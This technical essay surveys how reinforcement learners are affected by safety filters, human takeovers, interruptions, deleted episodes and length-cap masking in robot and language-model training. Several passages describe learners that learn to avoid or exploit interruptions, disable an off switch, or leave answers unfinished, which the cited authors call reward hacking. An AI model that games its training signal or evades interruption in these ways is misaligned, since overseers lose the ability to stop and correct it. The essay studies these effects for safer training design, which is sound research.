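When the override rule is a known formula, the trainer can include it in the policy that PPO scores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a shield that multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent samples from this shielded policy, which PPO can train directly. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which trains a policy to divide goods fairly, forbids some actions outright and applies the restriction to both the new and old probabilities in PPO's ratio. Suppose the permitted actions had a total probability of 0.4 under the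 old policy and 0.5 under the new one, and the chosen action had 0.2 under both. With the restriction, the probability of choosing that action falls from $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ to $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the correct ratio is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. Without the restriction, the ratio would be 1. This solution isn't available for human takeovers, because the trainer has no formula for the human's decisions.

### A direct comparison

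Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared logging the executed action with logging the intended one on a simulated quadrotor, with ten runs for each of five algorithms. When a safety filter replaced every unsafe action with a random safe one, logging the executed action made training worse, most clearly for PPO. It helped when a different filter moved each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The researchers suggest that, because this change was smaller, the policy could more plausibly have chosen the executed action. They recommend logging executed actions only with off-policy methods.

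Logging the intended action and subtracting a constant penalty whenever the filter intervened gave the best results and the fewest interventions. However, the filter stayed on throughout, so a policy that learned to work around it could do well. The experiment didn't test how the policies would have behaved without it.

If the filter is permanent, the designer wants the learner to adapt to it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner that treats the filter as part of its environment converges to the best safe policy, provided the filter prevents every violation, intervenes no more than necessary, and stays in place after training. In practice, a filter may turn several unsafe actions into the same safe one, so the learner can't tell from the results which of them was closest to being right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*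 (2025) finds that this loss of information does more harm when the filter is part of the policy than when it is part of the environment.

### Human takeovers in robotics

Many teams now train real robots with a human ready to take over the controls. Whether the human takes over depends heavily on the state. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot is about to fail or damage something and returns control once the robot can recover. *MILE* (2025) explicitly models the decision to intervene, assuming that people do so when they predict a failure.

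Unlike a shutdown, a takeover often improves the outcome, so a learner that takes overrides into account may come to rely on them. Suppose a careless grip leads to success 20% of the time if the robot continues alone and 90% if a human takes over, while a careful grip succeeds 70% of the time without help. A learner with the empirical objective values the careless grip at 0.9 and prefers it, so it succeeds only 20% of the time once the human has gone. A learner with the virtual objective values the careless grip at 0.2 and chooses the careful one, if it has seen enough unassisted attempts.

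Recent robot-learning systems commonly log the executed action and train off-policy, which fits the advice of Krasowski and colleagues. *BEE* (2026), for example, records the human's correction as the action. *SmoothRL* (2026), which gives the most detailed reasoning, says the learner should estimate the value of the action the robot executed, because that action produced the reward. Its target uses the policy's own next action, as Virtual Sarsa does, except for a fifth of a second of commands already on their way to the robot. A human's success after taking over therefore doesn't directly raise the estimated value of the mistake that made the takeover necessary.

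The same system also overrides its own plans. The robot plans 32 frames of movement at a time, but a new plan arrives every 6 frames. The first 6 frames of each plan are out of date on arrival, the robot executes the next 6, and newer plans replace the remaining 20. The policy learns values only through the 6 frames the robot executes.

After 250 training episodes, the robot's success rate rose from 39% to 94% at tossing an object into a bin, from 8% to 83% at capping a pen, and from 30% to 90% at cutting open a box. These figures come from one training run per task and 10 to 18 test attempts, with no comparison run that logged intended actions instead. They show that training on executed human actions can work well, but not how much of the gain came from using those actions rather than the intended ones. The policy also learned to imitate the human's corrections directly, which could account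 for part of the gain.

Imitation shares some of the difficulty that policy gradients have with executed actions, because the training data mix the behaviour of two controllers. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that always imitates its stored data gets pulled back and forth between the two controllers, even after it has improved. The share of data from each controller also matters. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), a driving policy sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode, even though a person had demonstrated this several times, because the brief demonstrations made up so little of the data. Drawing equal numbers of human and policy steps for each update solved the problem.

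Some methods deliberately make the learner respond to takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward at the moment the human steps in. RLIF's learner is off-policy but still learns to avoid takeovers, because the penalty is part of the reward. *OHP-RL* (2026) stores both the human's action and the robot action it replaced at each takeover. It uses the human's action to learn values, because the robot executed it, and trains the policy to prefer that action to the rejected one.

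## Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data

Deleting interrupted episodes and training on the rest, seemingly the simplest remedy, can itself bias the learner. It worked for the warehouse robot only because the rain was unrelated to how much a trip would have earned. Armstrong constructed a counterexample in which deletion makes the learner prefer the action that leads to more interruptions.

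### A gamble without its bad outcomes

In the simplest task that has Armstrong's values, the learner chooses between two actions, and the reward arrives one step later. One action gives a sure reward of 1/2, so it is worth $\gamma/2$. The other pays 2/3 half the time and otherwise leads to a state that pays nothing, so it is worth $\gamma/3$. The learner should take the sure reward.

Suppose the overseer interrupts whenever the learner enters the state that gives no reward, and the trainer deletes those episodes. Every gamble left in the data gave a reward of 2/3, so the estimate rises to $2\gamma/3$ and the learner starts to gamble. It gets less reward than before, and it enters the interrupted state in half of its episodes instead of never.

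If the trainer deletes only a fraction $d$ of the losing episodes, the estimate for the gamble is

$$\gamma\cdot\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-d)} = \frac{2\gamma}{3(2-d)}.$$

This estimate passes $\gamma/2$ at $d = 2/3$. With half of the losing episodes deleted, the estimate is $0.44\gamma$ and the learner still takes the sure reward. With 90% deleted, it is $0.61\gamma$ and the learner gambles. More training doesn't help, because losing episodes are deleted from the new data too.

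The whole error here comes from deleting the interrupted episodes. Recording each interruption as the end of the episode would have caused no error, because the interrupted state gives no reward and a return of zero is therefore correct.

Q-learning can ignore overrides, but it is no safer than other methods when interrupted episodes are deleted. Its target depends on the next state, and deletion changes how often each next state appears in the data.

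### The size of the error

Let $R$ be the return of an episode and $k$ its keep probability, the chance that it survives into the training data. The average return over the kept episodes is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[kR]}{\mathbb{E}[k]} = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,k)}{\mathbb{E}[k]}.$$

The covariance is positive if better episodes are more likely to be kept. For the gamble with full deletion, ignoring the discount, the true mean is 1/3, the covariance is 1/6 and the average keep probability is 1/2. The kept episodes therefore average $1/3 + (1/6)/(1/2) = 2/3$.

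Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer a questionnaire. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, points out that the error vanishes if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if responding is unrelated to the answer. For a given average keep probability, the largest possible error is

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[k]}-1},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns. At a 60% response rate, this is 0.82 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 out of 12.8 million adults filled in, it is 8.6. Armstrong's example is as bad as deletion can get for the number of episodes it removes. Half of the gambles survive and the returns have a standard deviation of 1/3, so the largest possible error is 1/3, and that is the actual error.

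If $k$ is never zero, a trainer who knows it can restore the average by weighting each kept episode by $1/k$. However, Armstrong proves in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that a related reweighting method can fail to converge even if every possible episode keeps occurring.

Deleting interrupted episodes can bias the data even when the overseer interrupts at random, because longer episodes are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an overseer has a 2% chance of interrupting a robot at every step. Without interruptions, half of the robot's attempts would fail after 10 steps and return 0, and the other half would succeed after 100 steps and return 1. A failure survives with probability $0.98^{10} = 0.82$ and a success with probability $0.98^{100} = 0.13$. If the trainer deletes every interrupted episode, the robot appears to succeed 14% of the time instead of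 50%. Logging random stops as endings only shortens the learner's horizon, but deleting the episodes also favours behaviour that finishes quickly.

Averages over uninterrupted episodes can still be useful for evaluation. Leike and colleagues score learners in the off-switch grid on those episodes alone. Pressing the button that disables the switch takes extra steps, so a learner that presses it scores slightly lower. They warn that training on this score could introduce a bias. For instance, a learner could raise its average by walking onto the interruption tile whenever an episode was going badly, because half the time it would be interrupted and the episode would be excluded.

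### What deletion does to a policy gradient

For a policy-gradient learner with baseline $b$, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the current policy produces episode $\tau$, $P = \mathbb{E}[k]$ the overall chance of being kept, and $m$ the mean return of the kept episodes. If only kept episodes contribute, the average update per episode started is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\,(R-b)\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\big] = \nabla(Pm) - b\,\nabla P = P\,\nabla m + (m-b)\,\nabla P.$$

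The first step uses $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$ and treats the baseline and the rule for deleting episodes as fixed during the update. The term $P\,\nabla m$ raises the average return of the episodes that are kept. The term $(m-b)\,\nabla P$ makes episodes more likely to be kept when $m > b$ and less likely when $m < b$.

Deleting an episode therefore has the same average effect as keeping it and giving it a return equal to the baseline, since such an episode would contribute $(b-b)\,\nabla\log p(\tau) = 0$. What the learner is taught about deleted episodes depends on how the trainer computes $b$:

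- **From the kept episodes only.** Then $b = m$, and the update is $P\,\nabla m$. There is no pressure on $P$, because a deleted episode counts as an average survivor. $P$ can still change as a side effect if the actions that raise $m$ also lead to more deletions.

- **From all episodes, including the deleted ones.** Then $b = \mathbb{E}[R]$, and $m - b$ is the covariance error from the previous formula. If the deleted episodes were worse than average, the learner is pushed to survive. If they were better than average, it is pushed to get its episodes deleted.

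- **No baseline.** Then $b = 0$, and the update is $\nabla(Pm)$, which is the same as giving every deleted episode a return of zero. This favours survival if the kept episodes have a positive average return, and deletion if it is negative.

In Armstrong's example with full deletion, the gamble is effectively worth $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12 b$, so the learner moves towards it whenever $b$ is above 1/3. The table gives the values for a learner that currently gambles half the time, again without discounting. The 75% of episodes it keeps average 0.56, compared with 0.42 for all its episodes.

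| Baseline | Return credited to a deleted episode | Effective value of the gamble | Learner moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of kept episodes | 0.56 | 0.61 | the gamble |
| Mean of all episodes | 0.42 | 0.54 | the gamble |
| None | 0 | 0.33 | the sure reward (0.5) |

With either of the first two baselines, the learner gambles more and more often until it always does. With no baseline, it correctly learns to avoid the gamble, but only because the deleted episodes really had a reward of 0. If their reward had been 1, the gamble's expected reward would have been 0.83, and avoiding it would have been a mistake.

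Subtracting a baseline normally doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p(\tau)] = 0$. After deletion, the corresponding average is $\nabla P$, which isn't zero if the policy affects which episodes survive.

The same thing happens when a trainer deletes parts of an episode after seeing how it turned out. In *MRC-MMAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images in three roles: searching for evidence, inspecting its own answer, and continuing the search if the evidence is too weak. A trainer could give credit or blame only to the role that seems responsible, such as the inspector when it rejects a correct answer. Wang and colleagues show that this generally changes the average update, because the choice of role depends on the outcome. They instead apply each episode's score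 to everything the model wrote in all three roles.

The formula also covers length caps and filters on a language model's outputs. In these cases, the probability of keeping an episode depends on the response's length or on what a monitor finds in it.

### Cancelling the slowest trials

Trainers also delete episodes for reasons unrelated to safety. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks on the command line. Some trials take far longer than others, so the scheduler launches 560, keeps the first 512 to finish for training and cancels the rest. In one training step, it cancelled 48 out of 561. The cancelled trials come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, and shuffling the order in which trials start doesn't change this.

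Bethlehem's bound implies that with 91% of the trials kept, the batch's mean reward can be off by at most 0.31 standard deviations. But the deleted trials come mainly from a few kinds of task, so it helps to apply the gradient formula to each task separately. If a task is slow whatever the model does, $P$ is constant for that task and $\nabla P = 0$. Cancellation then only reduces how much the model learns from the task, and a task that is cancelled nine times out of ten contributes a tenth of its normal update.

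If the model can choose between a fast and a slow approach, cancellation also affects which one it learns. The baseline in this system is a value network trained on the kept trials, so it comes closest to the first of the three cases, and nothing rewards speed directly. But each cancelled trial counts as an average one, so a slow approach that works better than average gets only part of the credit it deserves.

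Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 58% to 78% on the medium tasks of a command-line benchmark, but only from 30% to 33% on the hard ones. Losing hard trials to cancellation would contribute to such a gap. But success on hard tasks would probably improve more slowly anyway, so we can't tell from these scores how much the cancellations matter.

The same training code is stricter about missing data elsewhere. The model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and the trainer needs a record of which ones. If a record is missing, the code aborts instead of dropping the sample, because dropping it would select for episodes whose recording succeeded.

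### Deleting single steps

Deleting a whole episode removes its early steps because of something that happened later. In Armstrong's example, the step into the losing state is accurate evidence about the gamble, since nobody had interfered yet, but the trainer discards it only because the episode was later interrupted.

An alternative is to delete just the steps during which the overseer was in control. El Mhamdi and colleagues give a condition under which this is sound. Let $\Theta = 1$ if an interruption occurred during a step from state $s$ with action $a$, and $\Theta = 0$ otherwise. The condition is

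$$\Pr(\Theta \mid s,a,r,s') = \Pr(\Theta \mid s,a).$$

Given the state and the action, whether the overseer interrupted is independent of the reward $r$ and next state $s'$. So $\Pr(r,s' \mid s,a,\Theta=0) = \Pr(r,s' \mid s,a)$, and the kept steps contain each action's outcomes in the right proportions.

Whether the condition holds can depend on which step the software flags. In the gamble, the overseer takes over when the learner arrives in the losing state. If the software flags the steps that start in that state, the step into it stays in the data and the losing outcome still counts. If the software flags the step into the state, that step is deleted and the estimate rises to $2\gamma/3$, as it does when the whole episode is deleted. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that pruning every transition into and out of a state makes the learner treat the state as unreachable. Flagging the step into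 the state is an easy mistake to make with an emergency stop, because the last step before the stop is the obvious one to flag.

Even with correct flags, deleting steps leaves no data about a state where the overseer always interrupts, and it suits only learners that look one step ahead. Both limits also arise with overrides.

The effect on policy gradients depends on whether the overseer decides before or after the policy picks an action. If the decision depends only on the state, deleting the overridden steps doesn't push the policy to seek or avoid overrides at that step, because $\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$ still averages to zero over the actions. Many safety filters check the proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. Deleting the replaced steps brings back the term $(m-b)\,\nabla P$, where $P$ is now the chance that a proposed action passes the filter. If the baseline is computed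 from the kept steps, the policy gets no direct signal to stop proposing unsafe actions.

### When other agents are interrupted

A single Q-learner that logs executed actions doesn't need to delete overridden steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues needed deletion for groups of learners, where one agent's interruptions affect the results another agent sees.

In symbols, their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility requires that, for each agent $i$ in a group of $N$ and interruption probability $\theta$,

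$$\Pr\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(N)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big) = \Pr\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(N)}_t,s_t,a_t\big).$$

Whether Q-learning satisfies this definition depends on what the agent records as $a_t$. If every agent sees what all the others did and learns a value for each combination of actions, an interruption only changes which combination the agents learn about. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such "joint action learners" meet the definition if they explore enough. But with ten agents and five actions each, every agent's table needs almost 9.8 million values per state.

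Independent learners record only their own actions, so each needs just five values per state. To prove that they fail the definition, El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game in which two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. When interrupted, A must choose 0 and B must choose 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and makes a random choice with probability $\varepsilon$. If A chooses 0, it earns a point with probability

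$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when $\theta = 0.9$. A logs its own action correctly and uses Q-learning, but its update still depends on how often the overseer interrupts B.

If training continues at $\theta = 0.9$, the agents learn to mismatch. B chooses 1 at least 90% of the time, so A learns that 1 is the better choice, while B learns that 0 is better because A chooses 0 at least 90% of the time. When the overseer leaves, A chooses 1 and B chooses 0, and they get almost no reward until they relearn.

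El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal after each step on which any agent was interrupted, and having all of them delete that step. B always makes its own choice in the remaining steps, so A's estimates no longer depend on $\theta$. They prove that independent learners with this signal satisfy their definition.

Deleting interrupted episodes discards a lot of data. If the overseer interrupts each of $N$ agents independently with probability $\theta$, a fraction $(1-\theta)^N$ of the steps remains. For A and B at $\theta = 0.9$, that is 1%. For ten agents, it is 35% at $\theta = 0.1$ and 0.1% at $\theta = 0.5$. One reviewer called the pruning overly strong. The analysis covers only tables of values and includes no experiments.

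The proof also assumes that the overseer decides when to interrupt without looking at what the agents are about to do. Suppose the overseer overrides B only when B is about to choose 0. B then never chooses 0 in the remaining steps, so A learns that choosing 0 is never rewarded, even if B would choose 0 most of the time when left alone. Another reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper found a related gap in the submitted proof, where one step had dropped a condition on the agents' joint action.

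For learners that use neural networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest replaying stored steps more often if the agents had gone a long time without interruption before them. This could reduce overfitting to the situations that interruptions push agents into. It also avoids the error that deleting whole episodes introduces, because it selects steps by what happened before them. If the state contains everything relevant about the past, the outcomes of those steps are still representative.

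In the two-car example, Bob's car would have to know when Adam had braked by hand, so that it could leave those moments out of its training. The reviewer who found the gap in the proof noted that cars of different brands might not share this information. El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that don't communicate, and that cars would need common rules for announcing when a human had taken over.

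## Length limits and early stopping in language-model training

Developers who train a language model to reason cap the number of tokens it may write in a response, and the software cuts off any response that reaches the cap. The model normally gives its final answer at the end, so a response that is cut off has no answer to check and usually gets a reward of zero. Like a time limit in robot control, the cap may be part of the task or may only reduce the compute used in training.

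The cap mostly affects hard problems. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its answers averaged 5,042 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 15,956 tokens on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for American high-school students. Over 75% of its AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its MATH500 answers.

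They then trained the model with a cap of 8,192 tokens and scored unfinished responses as wrong. At first, more than 45% of the training responses hit the cap. Across four benchmarks, training cut the average response from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. But accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points, about twice the loss on MATH500. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell by 9.7 points on AIME and 6.2 on MATH500.

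Using 71% fewer tokens may be worth this loss to a developer who wants to spend less on each answer, but one who plans to let the model write 32,000 tokens on a hard problem has taught it the wrong habit. In robot control, the remedy is to bootstrap at the cutoff, but GRPO has no value estimates to bootstrap from. PPO has them, but its estimate at the cutoff would be a guess, because no training response continues past that point.

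### What an unfinished response teaches

The simplest option is to keep scoring unfinished responses as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, introduced an alternative called overlong filtering. It masks unfinished responses so that they contribute nothing to the update. Otherwise, training may penalize sound reasoning only because it is long, and the model could learn to avoid that reasoning.

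GRPO compares each response with the mean of its group, so a trainer who masks unfinished responses must decide whether to include them in that mean. Suppose the model writes 20 responses to a problem: 7 are right, 7 are wrong and 6 hit the length cap. Right responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The share that finish is $P = 0.7$, and their mean reward is $m = 0.5$. The mean of all 20 is 0.35. The table shows the advantages before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation.

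| Treatment of unfinished responses | Right answer | Wrong answer | Unfinished | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| Mask after computing advantages | +0.65 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Mask before computing advantages | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the coefficient of $\nabla P$ in the gradient formula for deleted episodes. It equals the average advantage of the finished responses minus that of the unfinished ones. Masking before computing advantages completely removes the pressure to finish, and masking afterwards leaves less than a third of it.

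Masking also makes an unfinished response better than a wrong one, so when an attempt is going badly, the update favours writing until the cap over committing to an answer. If 4 of the 7 wrong answers became unfinished responses, the accuracy of the finished ones would rise from 50% to 70%, although the model would solve no more problems. Writing until the cap is better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50% if masking happens before the baseline is computed, or below 35% if it happens after. If unfinished responses count as wrong, writing until the cap is never better than answering.

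### Penalising length gradually

A hard cap treats a response that finishes one token early very differently from one that needs one token more. *DAPO* also proposes a gradual penalty, which the trainer adds to the reward for correctness. For a response of length $|y|$, it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

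In *DAPO*'s settings, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, reaches half a point at 18,432 and a full point at 20,480, where the software cuts the response off. If the 6 unfinished responses in the example had lost a full point in addition to being marked wrong, the pressure to finish would have been 1.5. A wrong answer would then score a full point more than an unfinished response, so training would strongly favor guessing before the response reaches the limit.

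Liu, Zhou and colleagues instead reward short answers. They raise the length cap to 16,384 tokens, where it rarely cuts off an answer, and add 0.5 to the reward for correct answers that stay under a target such as 4,096 tokens. A correct answer over the target still earns the normal reward of 1, so it is never scored as a mistake.

A more elaborate version sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. One variant raised AIME accuracy by 6.1 points over the original model and used 63% fewer tokens, whereas the plain cap of 8,192 tokens had reduced accuracy. An earlier method instead rewarded responses for being shorter than others in their group. Total reward rose at first while training accuracy fell, because the model was writing overly short answers, particularly to simple questions.

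### Experiments with masking

*DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Adding overlong filtering raised the score to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. These techniques were added one after another, so the gains could differ in another order.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares all three treatments in the table, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and groups of 16 responses.

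In one training run without masking, about 40% of responses hit the length cap at the start. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because fewer responses hit the cap. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same period and then began to recover. Hard attempts that would previously have hit the cap were now finishing and entering that average, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model was reasoning worse.

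When He and colleagues masked truncated responses before computing advantages, the accuracy of finished responses kept rising, but so did the share that hit the cap, and overall accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking. It is also what we would expect if the model learned to leave unpromising attempts unfinished. Masking after computing advantages gave results in between.

They then tested the models with room for about 32,000 tokens, where the cap rarely matters. All three treatments gave the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME, but the unmasked model used far fewer tokens, so He and colleagues left masking out of their final recipe. In the first stage of that recipe, the average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. When they raised the cap in later stages, both length and accuracy increased again, so the first cap did not permanently shorten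 the model's answers.

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with PPO. PPO's baseline comes from a value network, the critic, so the effect of masking depends on whether the critic learns from unfinished responses. They prove that, with an accurate critic and whole responses treated as single actions, masking unfinished responses in both the policy and the critic optimises only the mean reward of the finished responses. This is the zero-pressure case in the table.

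They tested three treatments on open-ended programming problems with graded scores. The model had 9 billion parameters and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

- With masking in both networks, the reward of finished responses improved while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. The overall reward stayed low. The share of unfinished responses also rose in a mathematics experiment.
- With no masking, the reward repeatedly collapsed.
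- With masking in the policy only, which corresponds to masking after computing advantages, training was the most stable and reached the highest score, but unfinished responses still spiked near step 160.

Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the policy-only mask and added two changes to steady the critic. The full method beat ordinary PPO in programming, mathematics and search, with one run per method on each task. Those gains come from all three changes together, so they don't measure the benefit of the mask alone.

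### A benefit that shrinks as the cap rises

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at four successive length caps while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At each stage, they trained the same starting model with and without filtering. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the cap. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better, including when they tested both models at twice that cap.

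| Final stage of training | Maximum length in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without filtering | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With filtering | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without filtering | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The differences on the AIME are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that sampling alone gives the 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The gap of about 3 points on the newer version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is more convincing. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the unfiltered model's advantage to its more concise answers, which fit more easily within the length limit. But the gap on that benchmark didn't shrink when the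 limit doubled, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s length techniques, filtering and a gradual penalty, on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Filtering produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on models that write code, found that masking every unfinished response led to a rapid decline in training. Its alternative masks only some of the responses that reach the cap, and excludes any that are repetitive or that the checker has marked incorrect. The software detects repetition by comparing a response's last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Training with this partial mask was more stable and ended with higher performance than masking everything or nothing. Even so, masking 30% of the eligible responses made outputs lengthen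 about as fast as masking all of them. With heavier masking, performance reached its first peak sooner, but its highest peak was lower.

### Whether the gradient formula explains the disagreement

The formula correctly predicts that masking lengthens responses. Zhou et al. and He et al. found more unfinished responses when masking removed the pressure to finish, and *VL Norm* and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* report longer outputs with masking.

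Accuracy also depends on the probability $u$ that an unfinished response would have reached the right answer with more room. If the cap exists only to make training convenient, the response's average reward should be $u$. Scoring it as wrong gives it 0. Masking, like any deletion, in effect gives it the baseline, which in the example is 0.35 or 0.5, depending on whether unfinished responses count towards the mean. The treatment whose reward is closer to $u$ is better.

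If an 8,000-token cap cuts off many sound attempts and $u = 0.4$, masking after computing advantages credits those attempts with 0.35, which is nearly right, while scoring them as wrong is off by 0.4. If $u = 0.05$ at 32,000 tokens, scoring them as wrong is off by only 0.05, and masking gives them far too much credit. A low $u$ is plausible at high caps because *DAPO* reports that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repetition. This would explain why filtering helped less as Liu, Yang and colleagues raised the cap. If the same cap applies at deployment, an unfinished response is a failure and should score zero, whatever $u$ is.

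The formula doesn't explain why, at 8,000 tokens, Liu, Yang and colleagues found a notable benefit from filtering while He and colleagues found none once the model had enough room. Both groups trained 7-billion-parameter models, but from different starting points and on different questions. Liu, Yang and colleagues chose relatively simple problems for this stage, most of which a much larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A response that ran past 8,000 tokens on such a problem may have been less likely to succeed, which would reduce the benefit of filtering.

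A trainer can estimate $u$ by letting a sample of unfinished responses continue and checking their answers. *ESPO* (2026), a version of PPO that stops responses early, allows this kind of measurement during training. When a response meets the stopping condition, the model keeps writing, but the trainer masks every later token and can then count how many of the stopped responses would have been right. Running every response to the end loses the time that stopping would save, so outside an experiment, continuing only a sample would be more practical.

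### Groups with identical rewards

If all the responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This happens when a problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds, or so hard that every attempt fails. *DAPO* drops such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones, a technique called dynamic sampling. This raised the model's AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's successive changes.

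Dropping these groups changes which problems appear in the batch. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 16 responses per problem, the filter keeps a problem that the model solves 1% of the time in only 15% of cases, but it almost always keeps one that the model solves half the time. This makes the policy updates larger and less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. Each dropped group would have added zero, so the average over the kept groups is the average over all groups divided by the fraction kept.

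This argument covers only the policy-gradient term. Many trainers also add an entropy term, which keeps the model's choices varied and still acts on groups with identical rewards. He et al. dropped these groups partly because the entropy term gained relative weight when many groups had zero advantage. At the start of each stage, they also permanently removed problems that the model had solved every time in the previous stage. If the model later gets worse at such a problem, it no longer has data from that problem to correct the decline.

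Masking responses that hit the length cap can remove all differences in reward within a group. Suppose 14 of 16 responses to a hard problem hit the cap and the other 2 are correct. If the trainer scores the 14 as wrong, each correct response gets an advantage of +2.65. If the trainer masks them before computing advantages, only two equal rewards remain, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the correct responses.

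*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) preserves a signal under a short cap by asking several questions in one response. If a response contains $N$ questions and response $j$ has $C_j$ correct answers before the cutoff, its advantage before any rescaling is

$$a_j = \frac{C_j - \bar C}{N},$$

where $\bar C$ is the group's mean. Suppose four responses to a set of four questions all hit the cap after 3, 2, 2 and 1 correct answers. Their advantages are $+0.25$, $0$, $0$ and $-0.25$, although none of the responses finished. With a single question per response, all four would have scored zero. The method works only if the trainer keeps unfinished responses in the update, so overlong filtering would defeat it. Since neither the average reward nor the share of unfinished responses reveals whether any signal is left, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* recommends tracking the fraction of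 groups whose rewards differ.

### Stopping a whole group early

Dynamic sampling drops a group only after the model has generated all its responses. For agents that take many steps per task, generation takes most of the compute. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) therefore try to predict partway through generation whether a group's rewards will all be the same.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Each group had eight attempts at the same task, each limited to 30 steps. After ten steps, the software compared the action sequences of every pair of attempts. It counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divided by the length of the longer one. If the average over all pairs was below 0.12, the attempts were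 nearly identical, and the software stopped the group and dropped it from training.

In a set of 100 complete groups, 39 had identical rewards. The rule would have stopped 21 groups, including 17 of those 39. The other 4 had mixed rewards, so the model could have learned from them. The rule would have lost 3.3% of the training signal, measured by the size of the advantages, compared with 12.4% for stopping a random 20% of groups.

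In full training runs with four random seeds, early stopping reduced total time by 10.7% on average. The success rate on 50 unseen tasks was 44.0%, compared with 41.5% for ordinary training. The 2.5-point difference isn't statistically significant, since the seeds gave differences of +4, +6, +2 and −2 points. Zhai and Wang attribute any real gain to larger updates. The trainer averages the loss over all attempts, including those with an advantage of zero, so removing many of the zeros made the average gradient 16% larger. They say a higher learning rate in ordinary training could have a roughly similar effect.

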